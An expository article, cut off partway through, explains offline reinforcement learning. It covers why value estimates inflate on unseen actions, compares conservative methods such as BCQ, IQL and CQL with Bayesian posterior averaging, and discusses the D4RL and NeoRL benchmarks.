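# Conservatism and Bayesian posterior averaging in offline reinforcement learning

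## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why value estimates go wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Usually the program learns by trial and error. It acts, sees what reward follows, and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns a decision rule from a fixed dataset of decisions that people or other programs made earlier, together with their results. It does not interact with the environment during training.

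The setting suits fields where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medical treatment as one example. The actions are the tests and treatments a physician can order, and the data come from past patients' histories, because letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable. A useful program would do better than the physicians in the record, so it must sometimes act differently from them, but the record has the least information about decisions that nobody made.

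Most methods respond to this with conservatism, also called pessimism. They lower the estimated value of actions or states that the dataset covers poorly, or keep the program away from them. The Bayesian alternative keeps a probability distribution over all the environments that fit the data and looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward over that distribution. Both approaches use the same formal set-up and have to deal with the same failure.

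### States, actions and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner used in nearly every paper on the subject, the state describes the positions and speeds of the body and joints, an action is a set of forces on the joints, and the reward comes mostly from moving forward.

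A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A static (Markov) policy looks only at the current state. A history-dependent policy can also use what has happened earlier in the episode, which lets it learn during deployment. The goal is the highest expected discounted return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

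With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Many algorithms do not search for a policy directly. They estimate a Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*): the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy afterwards. If that policy is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

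Here *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ ranges over the actions available there. An agent with the right Q-values need only pick the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning trains a neural network with this equation. For each recorded step, it computes the right-hand side from its current estimates, then adjusts the network to move its output for (*s*, *a*) towards that target. Using the current estimate of future value as part of the training target is called bootstrapping. When actions are continuous, as with joint forces, it is impossible to check every action for the maximum, so "actor-critic" methods train a second network, the policy, to output actions to which the Q-network assigns high values.

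In the offline version, only the source of the data changes. The learner has a fixed dataset of steps (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s*′) collected by a behaviour policy, which may be a single policy or a mixture of several. The learner usually does not know this policy. Running Q-learning on the dataset without collecting more data often fails badly.

### How a missing action becomes an inflated value

The failure stems from distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy meets. Some of the harm occurs at deployment. Suppose somebody labels every state in the dataset with the best action, and a policy trained on those labels errs in 1% of states like those in the dataset. One mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and further mistakes follow. In the bound that Levine and colleagues cite,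 the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length, but the growth would be linear if training also included the states that the policy itself reaches. Over 100 steps, leaving aside a constant, that means up to 100 mistakes in the first case and 1 in the second.

Shift in the actions causes errors earlier, during training. The next state *s*′ in each recorded step comes from the dataset, so the network has been trained on it, or at least on states like it, but the maximum over *a*′ can select an action that nobody took in that state. The network has no target to fit for such an action, so its output is an extrapolation from other cases. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and listed two causes besides absent data. In a random environment, a finite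 sample of next states misrepresents the true probabilities. Training also weights each step by how common it is in the dataset, so accuracy can be poor for states and actions that are rare in the dataset but common under the learned policy.

Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over actions turns them into a consistent upward bias. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages about 1.54, so the highest estimate averages about 0.5 + 0.154, or 0.65. It would average about 0.56 with two actions and 0.69 with twenty, though the best action is worth 0.5 in every case.

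This overestimation does not require independent or normally distributed errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if *m* actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have mean square *C*, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)). For ten actions and *C* = 0.01, that is about 0.03. They also point out that uniform overestimation does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking of actions. Offline, however, overestimation is far from uniform. Suppose nine actions are common in the data, each with a true value of 0.5 and an error of 0.02, while a tenth never appears and has a true value of 0.2 and an error of 0.5. The tenth will still look like the best choice about one time in four.

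Bootstrapping then passes the inflated number backward. The maximum at *s*′ is part of the target for the action that led to *s*′, which in turn feeds the target for the step before. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as an inequality. Let ζ be the total error of the Q-values after training round *k*, and δ the part that arises freshly in that round because the network misses its target. Then

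$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Each step back therefore shrinks the accumulated error slightly, by the factor γ, and adds new error, so the total can get large. If every state along a long path added the bias of 0.154 from the example above, then with γ = 0.99 the total would approach 0.154/(1 − 0.99), or about 15, on actions worth 0.5.

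An agent that learns online corrects an overestimate when it tries the action and receives a lower reward than it predicted. The error may even help by prompting exploration. An offline agent cannot try the action, so its policy keeps moving towards whatever the network overrates.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this feedback matters with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated one-legged hopper. In one experiment, they trained two agents side by side for a million steps on an identical stream of data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial and its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's stayed stable. Since the algorithm and data were the same, the gap must come from whether an agent's own choices were tried in the environment. Training the offline agent on a large dataset collected with heavy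 random noise, for variety, did not fix the problem. Training it on a million steps from an expert did not help either, because the agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, whose extrapolated values were higher.

Kumar and colleagues found the same with another actor-critic algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah. The learned policy earned negative returns while its Q-values became enormous, and more data did not fix it. Levine and colleagues describe the typical learning curve as "unlearning", in which performance rises and then collapses as training goes on. This looks like overfitting, except that it generally does not ease as the dataset grows.

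Double Q-learning, a general remedy for selection bias that long predates the offline debate, trains two value functions and uses one to choose the next action and the other to score it. In the ten-action example, an independent second estimate of the winning action would average 0.5, the correct value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN, the best-known deep-learning version, only partly removes the bias because its two networks are not fully separate. In the offline setting, two networks that were never trained on an action can also be wrong about it in the same direction. Such remedies do not count as explicit conservatism, which is pessimism that a designer deliberately builds into policy learning, so a method can use them and still count as Bayesian.

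### Learning a model of the environment

Q-learning and related methods are model-free, which means they estimate values directly from the recorded steps. Model-based methods first train a world model, a network that predicts the reward and next state for any state and action. They can then train the policy on rollouts, which are sequences of steps generated by the world model. Rollouts can include actions that the behaviour policy never took.

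World models introduce errors of their own. In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so a small mistake shifts the input and makes the next prediction worse. The model may soon be predicting from states unlike anything in its training data. If each step enlarged the error by 10%, it would be more than a hundred times its original size after 50 steps. This compounding model error is the usual argument for keeping rollouts short. Most model-based methods also train a Q-function on the imagined steps, so they are subject to bootstrapping errors too.

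It therefore helps to know where a model is guessing. The common tool is an ensemble: several models trained separately on the same data, from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful the models should end up with similar predictions. Where data are missing, nothing forces them to agree. The spread of their predictions,

$$U(s,a) = \mathrm{std}\left(\mu_1(s,a), \dots, \mu_N(s,a)\right)$$

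with μ standing for each model's average prediction, serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of data and that more data would remove.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of arm 0. An ensemble of reward models trained on this dataset disagreed about ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0. Disagreement doesn't measure the randomness of the payouts themselves. Each pull of arm 0 is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and more data wouldn't change that, but the models agree on the average payout. Disagreement is also only a proxy for ignorance, because models with the same architecture and training data can agree on a wrong answer.

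### Coverage is not quality

"Good data" can mean two different things in this field. Coverage is how much of the relevant state-action space the dataset contains. Dataset quality is how good the recorded behaviour is. They vary separately, as four imaginary datasets of car trips show, all meant for learning to cross a city quickly:

| | Broad coverage | Narrow coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | Skilled taxi drivers' trips over the whole street map | A courier's trips, always along the one fastest route |
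| **Low quality** | A learner's aimless driving through every street | A bus that makes the same slow detour every day |

The courier's log is excellent for imitation and treacherous for Q-learning, since it contains no evidence that other turnings are worse. The learner's log is useless to imitate, yet it may hold everything needed to plan a fast route. Levine and colleagues make the same point about a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random. No action is then outside the dataset's distribution, and standard actor-critic methods can do very well without any correction. (Random behaviour covers the actions in the states it reaches. A robot that flails at random may never reach the states in which it runs.)

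A dataset can also cover a route without containing a complete trip along it. If one logged journey goes from A to B and another goes from B to C, an algorithm that can join them can learn to get from A to C. Researchers call this stitching.

The learner often cannot determine quality from the dataset. In the slot-machine example, the same record of arm 0 is perfect behaviour if arm 1 pays out 10% of the time and poor behaviour if arm 1 pays out 90% of the time.

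### The benchmarks and the normalised score

Two collections of datasets carry most of the experimental argument. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released the older one. It pairs each dataset, typically a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy, because testing on a real system is hard to standardise and estimating a policy's return from old data is unreliable. Its best-known tasks are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three simulated bodies that must learn to move forward. The main types of dataset for them are:

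- **random**, from an untrained policy;
- **medium**, from a policy whose online training the researchers stopped early;
- **medium-replay**, everything that policy experienced up to that point in its training;
- **medium-expert**, an equal mixture of expert and weaker behaviour.

D4RL also contains harder tasks, such as AntMaze and Adroit. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze. Adroit uses a simulated hand to handle objects, and some of its data comes from human demonstrations.

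Returns on different tasks are not comparable, so papers report a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0, and a reference expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0, so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores 50.6. The score uses the undiscounted sum of rewards. It can exceed 100 because the expert on the locomotion tasks is a trained agent, not the best possible one.

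In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) argued that such benchmarks overstate how well the algorithms work. Existing datasets were large and came from highly exploratory policies, whereas the operators of a real plant stick to what they know works and produce small, repetitive logs. For each NeoRL task, they trained an agent to convergence and then collected data with weaker policies from the same training run, at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the converged agent's return. The resulting low, medium and high datasets come in sizes of 99, 999 and 9,999 trajectories. The tasks include an industrial control simulator, stock trading and energy storage in buildings, as well as the three moving bodies. Recent papers mostly use only the moving bodies. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for example, follows earlier studies in using those three, with 1,000 trajectories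 each and D4RL's score. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a successor, NeoRL2, whose tasks are modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and health care and include delayed effects and outside disturbances.

Qin and colleagues' second criticism applies to nearly every score in this literature. Researchers commonly tune an offline algorithm's settings by running the policy in the true environment, which a real user of offline learning could not do. When Qin and colleagues tried to choose settings from data alone, the available methods hardly beat random selection. Ni and colleagues, who argue for the Bayesian side, follow the common practice, and the conservative methods they compare against were tuned the same way. Comparisons between the two sides may still hold, but the absolute scores are probably too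 high for both.

### Two objectives for one dataset

If the dataset leaves some actions untried, many environments fit it equally well: they agree on everything in the record and differ elsewhere. Call this collection the uncertainty set, 𝔐, and write *J*(π, *m*) for the return of policy π in environment model *m*. The conservative objective, in its purest form, is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J(\pi, m)$$

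This means scoring each policy by its performance in the worst environment that the data still allow, and choosing the policy whose worst case is best. Practical algorithms soften this, for instance by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

The Bayesian objective needs one more ingredient, a prior: a probability for each environment before seeing any data. As Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, set it out, the prior and the dataset *D* together give a posterior over world models, *P*(*m* | *D*), proportional to *P*(*m*) × *P*(*D* | *m*). The objective is then

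$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\left[J(\pi, m)\right]$$

The Bayesian objective is a policy's average return over the environments that fit the data, weighted by how probable each one is. The best policy under this objective generally depends on the history of the episode, since what happens during deployment is evidence about which environment is the real one.

When the uncertainty set is the posterior's support, meaning the environments to which the posterior gives some probability, the Bayesian value of any policy is at least as high as its conservative value, because an average cannot be lower than the minimum. A city example from Ghosh and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows how the two objectives can lead to different choices. The data cover the main road well and a shorter side street hardly at all. The main road returns 6 for certain. The side street returns 10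 if it is clear, which has a posterior probability of 80%, and 0 if it is blocked. A driver who must commit to one route and uses the conservative objective values the side street at 0 and takes the main road, while one who uses the Bayesian objective values the side street at 8 and takes it. The 8 is an expectation under the posterior, not a guaranteed return, so if the street is actually blocked, the Bayesian driver gets 0 while the conservative one still gets 6.

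## How conservative methods work

Worst-case reasoning keeps the driver in the city example on the main road. Applying it literally would require searching through every environment that fits the data for each candidate policy. This is infeasible for a robot with continuous states and a neural network policy, so practical algorithms use rules that need less computation. Some rule out actions missing from the data, some lower the estimated values of those actions, some penalise uncertainty about a learned model, and some train the model to predict poor outcomes for the policy.

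*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that designers of online algorithms usually raise value estimates in uncertain regions so that the agent goes there and collects informative data. An offline agent cannot collect new data, so the same bonus would lead it to choose actions that the dataset poorly supports. Pessimistic algorithms therefore lower value estimates in uncertain regions.

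Suppose the dataset contains two actions in some state, A and B, and the Q-network assigns them values of 6 and 4. A third action, C, is not in the dataset, but the network extrapolates a value of 9 for it. Ordinary Q-learning passes the 9 back to earlier states.

### Keeping to recorded actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, is the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed after diagnosing extrapolation error. For a finite set of states and actions, it changes only the range of the maximum in the training target:

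$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in D} Q(s',a')$$

In the example, the target uses 6. If the environment is deterministic and every recorded next state has a recorded continuation, this rule finds the best policy among those that take only actions recorded in the data for each state. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, and it can do better by combining parts of different episodes.

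Continuous actions rarely recur exactly, so the deep-learning version of BCQ uses similar actions instead. It trains a generative model to propose *n* actions like those in the data for a given state, adjusts each by at most Φ using another network, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ is equivalent to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and to Q-learning with unlimited candidates and unrestricted adjustment.

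Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed, and on a fourth. The fourth contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on all four, and it used the same settings throughout. Behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the data, did best on the clean expert data but poorly on the noisy data.

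BCQ still asks the Q-network about generated actions, which may not be in the dataset. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed that step. Their method, IQL, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It learns a state value *V*(*s*) with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,w \cdot \big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge V(s) \\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

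The result, called an expectile, does not depend on action C. If A and B are equally common and τ = 0.5, *V* is the average of their values, 5. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when *V* is below an action's value as when it is above, so *V* rises to 5.8. As τ approaches 1, *V* approaches 6, the value of the best recorded action.

IQL then trains *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) with an ordinary squared error. The two stages are separate because taking a high expectile of the whole target would overrate an action that once happened to lead to a good state. With separate stages, the expectile is taken only over actions, and the second stage averages over next states. Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(*Q* − *V*)) so that the policy copies better actions more.

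An algorithm that keeps to recorded actions can still find new routes by stitching together parts of different trajectories. The medium and large AntMaze datasets require this because few or none of their trajectories come close to a good route from start to goal. Over six AntMaze datasets, Kostrikov and colleagues report total scores of 378.0 for IQL, 125.3 for a method that estimates the behaviour policy's values and improves on them only once, and 100.2 for behaviour cloning.

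### Lowering learned values

A second approach leaves every action available but lowers the values of unfamiliar ones. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding a term to the usual loss:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

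Here π_β is the behaviour policy, as estimated from the recorded actions. The logarithm is a soft version of the maximum. For action values of 6, 4 and 9 it equals 9.05, and about 95% of its downward push falls on action C, which has the value 9. The next term raises the values of the recorded actions, and the squared error keeps those values close to their targets. No comparable term supports C's value, so it falls until it no longer dominates the logarithm. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push.

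Kumar and colleagues first considered a version without the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions. With a large enough α, this version gives a lower bound on the value of every action in every recorded state, but Levine and colleagues note that it tends to underestimate far too much. The full loss guarantees only that the policy's average value in a state is not overestimated, so its estimates can stay closer to the true values. On Hopper's medium dataset, the first version's predictions were 156.70 below the policy's actual return, while the full version's were only 7.48 below. Taking the minimum of 20 ordinary Q-networks gave predictions 885,000 too high. These measurements matter because the proofs do not cover deep networks in general.

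CQL can also be understood as penalising the policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the idealised case, it maximises return in the environment implied by the data, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. If the learned policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took with probability *p*, the penalty in that state is proportional to 1/*p* − 1, which is 1 for an action taken half the time and 99 for one taken 1% of the time.

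An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, objected that such methods hold the agent back from unfamiliar actions without asking whether the network can predict their values well. Their alternative starts from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic algorithm that favours some randomness in the policy. SAC commonly trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. SAC-N trains *N* of them:

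$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a')$$

(This leaves out SAC's bonus for randomness.) If the networks' estimates are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the lowest averages *m* − *k*σ, where *k* is about 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. Selection bias, which inflated the maximum over actions in ordinary Q-learning, here lowers the estimate.

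Suppose an agent scores each action by the lowest estimate from its networks. The estimates for action C average 9 with a standard deviation of 4, while those for action A average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With two networks, the expected score is about 6.7 for C and 5.9 for A, so C ranks higher. With ten, it is about 2.8 for C and 5.7 for A, so A ranks higher. If all ten networks gave C an estimate of 9, the agent could choose it.

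SAC-N beat CQL by a large margin on several datasets, but An and colleagues needed 500 networks to train it stably on Hopper's medium dataset. They traced the problem to how the networks' Q-values change with the action. Training makes these values agree at recorded actions. If they also change at the same rate as the action changes, they still agree at nearby actions that aren't in the data, so taking the minimum of their values imposes almost no penalty there. An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, adds a loss term that makes the rates of change differ, and it needs as little as a tenth as many networks.

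### Penalising uncertainty about a learned model

Model-based methods can apply pessimism to imagined experience. MOPO, from 2020, trains an ensemble of world models and then runs an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on short rollouts with a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here *u* measures the model's uncertainty and λ is the penalty per unit of uncertainty. In the city example, the side street has an average return of 8 with a standard deviation of 4, while the main road always returns 6. If *u* is the standard deviation, the side street's value after the penalty is 8 − 4λ, so the driver prefers it only when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 2 its value is 0, as under the worst-case rule.

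Accounts differ on what MOPO's *u* measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as epistemic uncertainty that comes from disagreement within the ensemble. Ni and colleagues call it aleatoric, which means randomness in the environment. The difference matters for the slot machine with one recorded arm, because a penalty on randomness would penalize that arm even though its average payout is known from the dataset.

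MOReL, also from 2020, penalizes uncertainty more harshly. When the ensemble's disagreement about a state and action exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives a large penalty. This keeps estimates of future value from the uncertain region out of the training targets. Ni and colleagues argue that this is why MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps even when its model's errors compound badly, while MOPO, which keeps bootstrapping, typically stops after one to five.

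Later methods mostly changed the measure of uncertainty. MOBILE, from 2023, compares the Bellman targets implied by different models in the ensemble. It penalizes disagreement about the next state only lightly when the predicted states have equal value, but heavily when a small difference between them determines whether a robot falls.

### Training against an adversarial model

The methods above fix the world model before they train the policy. RAMBO, from 2022, keeps training both. The policy learns to earn a high return in the model, while the model learns to give that policy a low return without straying far from the data. In the notation of Ni and colleagues, the adversary can choose from

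$$\mathfrak{M} = \left\{ m : \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[d\big(m(s,a),\, m_D(s,a)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

where *m*_D is the model that the recorded frequencies imply, *d* is a distance between probability distributions, and ε is the adversary's freedom. Because the average runs over the dataset, the constraint is strong on the main road and weak on the side street. The adversary can block the side street at almost no cost in fit, but blocking the main road would contradict thousands of records. Of the practical methods, this is closest to the pure objective of maximising the worst-case return.

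ARMOR (2023) instead trains its adversarial model to minimise the learned policy's advantage over a reference policy. Making every policy do badly does not in itself reduce that advantage, so the pessimism applies to whether the learned policy improves on the reference.

### The worst case behind the rules

BCQ's rule makes no mention of an adversary, but Ni and colleagues prove that it solves a worst-case problem exactly. Suppose rewards lie between −*r*_max and *r*_max. Take the set of all environments that match the recorded frequencies for recorded actions and send every unrecorded action to an absorbing state, with any rewards in the allowed range. The worst of these pays −*r*_max at every step after an unrecorded action, which adds up to

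$$-r_{\max}\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = -\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

For *r*_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100. No policy can do worse than this in any environment with these rewards, so no recorded action can have a lower value. The maximum over all actions therefore equals the maximum over recorded ones, which is BCQ's target. The same holds for IQL as τ approaches 1. MOReL uses nearly the same imaginary environment in its rollouts, but its penalty begins based on ensemble disagreement instead of absence from the data.

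This worst case is unrealistic as a forecast, because a joint force that differs from a recorded one by a thousandth would not ruin a robot forever. The equivalence shows that the rule makes a very strong assumption when taken literally, which is why deep-learning versions rely on similarity and generalisation. Kumar and colleagues say that robust MDPs, the formal name for such worst-case problems, tend to be highly conservative in policy improvement. They expected CQL to be less conservative because it does not underestimate the value of every action.

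Penalties correspond to a softer problem, in which the adversary may choose any distribution *m* over next states but pays for moving away from a reference distribution *m*\*. Let the payment be *c* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With *V* for the value of the next state, the adversary solves

$$\min_m \; \mathbb{E}_{m}[V] + c\,\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, m^*)$$

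Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives *m*(*s*′) proportional to *m*\*(*s*′) exp(−*V*(*s*′)/*c*). The adversary shifts probability towards bad outcomes, and it shifts more when *c* is low. Substituting this back gives the minimum, which a series expansion turns into a mean and a variance:

$$-c \log \mathbb{E}_{m^*}\left[e^{-V/c}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{m^*}[V] - \frac{1}{2c}\mathrm{Var}_{m^*}[V] + O\!\left(\frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

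An agent that guards against a limited adversary therefore behaves approximately like one that subtracts a variance penalty. If we take the side street's 80% chance of being clear as the reference distribution, the street's value has mean 8 and variance 16. At *c* = 25, the exact value is 7.65 and the approximation gives 7.68. The approximation is least accurate when the pessimism is strong. At *c* = 5, the exact value is 5.88, below the main road's 6, but the approximation gives 6.40 and would still favor the side street.

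The derivation also matches working algorithms only loosely in what it penalises, which is variance in the next state's value due to the environment's own randomness. An ensemble's variance mixes that randomness with uncertainty about the environment, and many algorithms penalise disagreement about states or rewards instead of values. Ni and colleagues therefore describe the ensemble's variance as a practical surrogate. The derivation supports the general form of the penalty but doesn't determine which *u* or λ to use.

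### Why the field adopted pessimism

Researchers adopted conservative methods because offline reinforcement learning without conservatism often scored about zero. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with plain SAC and behaviour cloning on D4RL, which includes random-expert datasets that combine data from a random policy and an expert.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | SAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 2.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
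| hopper-random | 9.8 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 6.6 | 0.9 | 79.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 111.0 |
| walker2d-random-expert | 0.7 | 0.8 | 91.1 |

SAC nearly matched CQL on random data, which cover many actions, but failed on the other three datasets. Behaviour cloning matched CQL on one of those three but learned almost nothing from the mixture of random and expert data, where CQL did very well.

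Ghosh and colleagues, who argue for the Bayesian side, published a similar comparison in 2022. SAC scored 0.8 on halfcheetah-medium-replay and −0.3 on walker2d-medium, while CQL scored 46.2 and 74.5. SAC did better on halfcheetah-medium, averaging 55.2 to CQL's 44.4, but its results had a reported spread of 27.8 over four training runs.

These scores are dated. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that early versions of the D4RL datasets generally produce lower scores than later ones and that some papers mixed the two. On the newer versions, they measured 45.5 and 72.5 for CQL on the two datasets where SAC failed, so the contrast between CQL and SAC there doesn't depend on the version. But on hopper-medium-replay, Ghosh and colleagues list a CQL score of 48.6, while Kostrikov and colleagues list 95.0.

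### Newer conservative methods

Recent methods keep the pessimism but refine how they apply it. LEQ, from 2025, trains its value function by lower expectile regression, which uses IQL's asymmetric loss with τ below 0.5, so low targets count for more than high ones. For example, with equally likely targets of 4 and 6 and τ = 0.1, the estimate is 4.2. This guards against overly optimistic predictions from LEQ's model, unlike the high expectile in IQL, which serves to find the best recorded action.

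VIPO, also from 2025, adds a term to the world model's training loss. The model is still trained to fit the recorded next states, but the new term penalises any difference between the behaviour policy's value under the model and its value in the real environment. The behaviour policy generated the dataset, so its value is one of the few that an algorithm can estimate without much extrapolation. The term can penalise a robot model that predicts most joint angles accurately but misjudges whether the robot falls.

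ROMI (*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, 2026) also uses values to train the model, in a robust form and with weights that adapt during training. SUMO (2025) measures uncertainty with a nearest-neighbour search, and ADM-v2 (2026) combines an uncertainty penalty with full-episode rollouts.

Scores have risen over time. Ni and colleagues collected results for 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, on which CQL averages 61.6, MOPO 70.3, EDAC 76.0, MOBILE 80.0 and VIPO 83.6. LEQ averages 76.9 on these datasets, but its 64.9 on AntMaze is the highest among the model-based methods they compare. A Bayesian method therefore has to compete with much stronger methods than CQL, which dates from 2020.

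### The costs of conservatism

Pessimism steers a policy away from unfamiliar actions, good or bad, and a designer has to decide how strongly. Ghosh and colleagues' first objection is that performance is sensitive to the exact degree of conservatism. The conservative papers support this. Kumar and colleagues adjust CQL's α automatically for continuous actions but set it by hand for discrete ones. Kostrikov and colleagues use τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for locomotion, τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for AntMaze, and β = 0.5 for Adroit. Model-based methods also typically require tuning λ and the rollout length.

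The wrong setting can hurt performance. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a high τ was crucial in AntMaze, where the algorithm has to stitch trajectories together. But *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), which altered IQL one design choice at a time, reports that a high τ cut its total return by 16.2%. Omitting reward normalisation, which is unrelated to pessimism, cut it by 17.2%, so the coefficient is not the only sensitive setting. Ni and colleagues found that a penalty greatly improved their own Bayesian algorithm on three datasets, but each dataset needed a different λ.

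More bad data can also make a conservative method perform worse. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data in varying proportions for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. CQL's penalty for departing from the behaviour policy would explain this. If nine steps in ten are random, the expert's actions are rare in the data, and CQL heavily penalises the policy for preferring them.

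Some drawbacks appear only when training continues online. Kostrikov and colleagues gave offline-trained agents another million steps in the environment. CQL rose to 99.4 on both of the smallest mazes, but on one medium maze it fell from 23.0 to 0, while IQL climbed from 72.0 to 95.0. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. Contrary to a common assumption among designers, a larger conservatism coefficient failed to make later online training safer by keeping the model closer to its starting point. This happened when the model found unfamiliar outputs that its reward model overrated.

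Researchers usually tune the conservatism coefficient by trying several values in a simulator and keeping the best. Qin and colleagues objected that a hospital or factory with only a dataset cannot do this. In CQL's theory, the coefficient α needed for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, but its formula contains constants that depend on the unknown environment. Ni and colleagues mention two methods from 2023 that instead adjust the degree of conservatism during deployment, without retraining.

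## What the guarantees for pessimism prove

Benchmark scores can't show how much of a conservative method's success comes from pessimism and how much from tuning in the simulator. Theoretical guarantees avoid this problem because they bound a policy's loss, the gap between its expected return and that of the best policy, using only assumptions about the dataset and the penalty. These bounds favour pessimism under one kind of worst case, in which the data cover a good policy, but under another kind pessimism has no advantage over simpler rules.

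### Three sources of loss

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1. An algorithm works backward from the last step and estimates a Q-value at each step *h*. Let ι be the amount by which an estimate falls short of the correct target, given the algorithm's own estimates for the next step, so that a negative ι means overestimation. Write π\* for the best policy and π̂ for the learned one. The loss is then exactly

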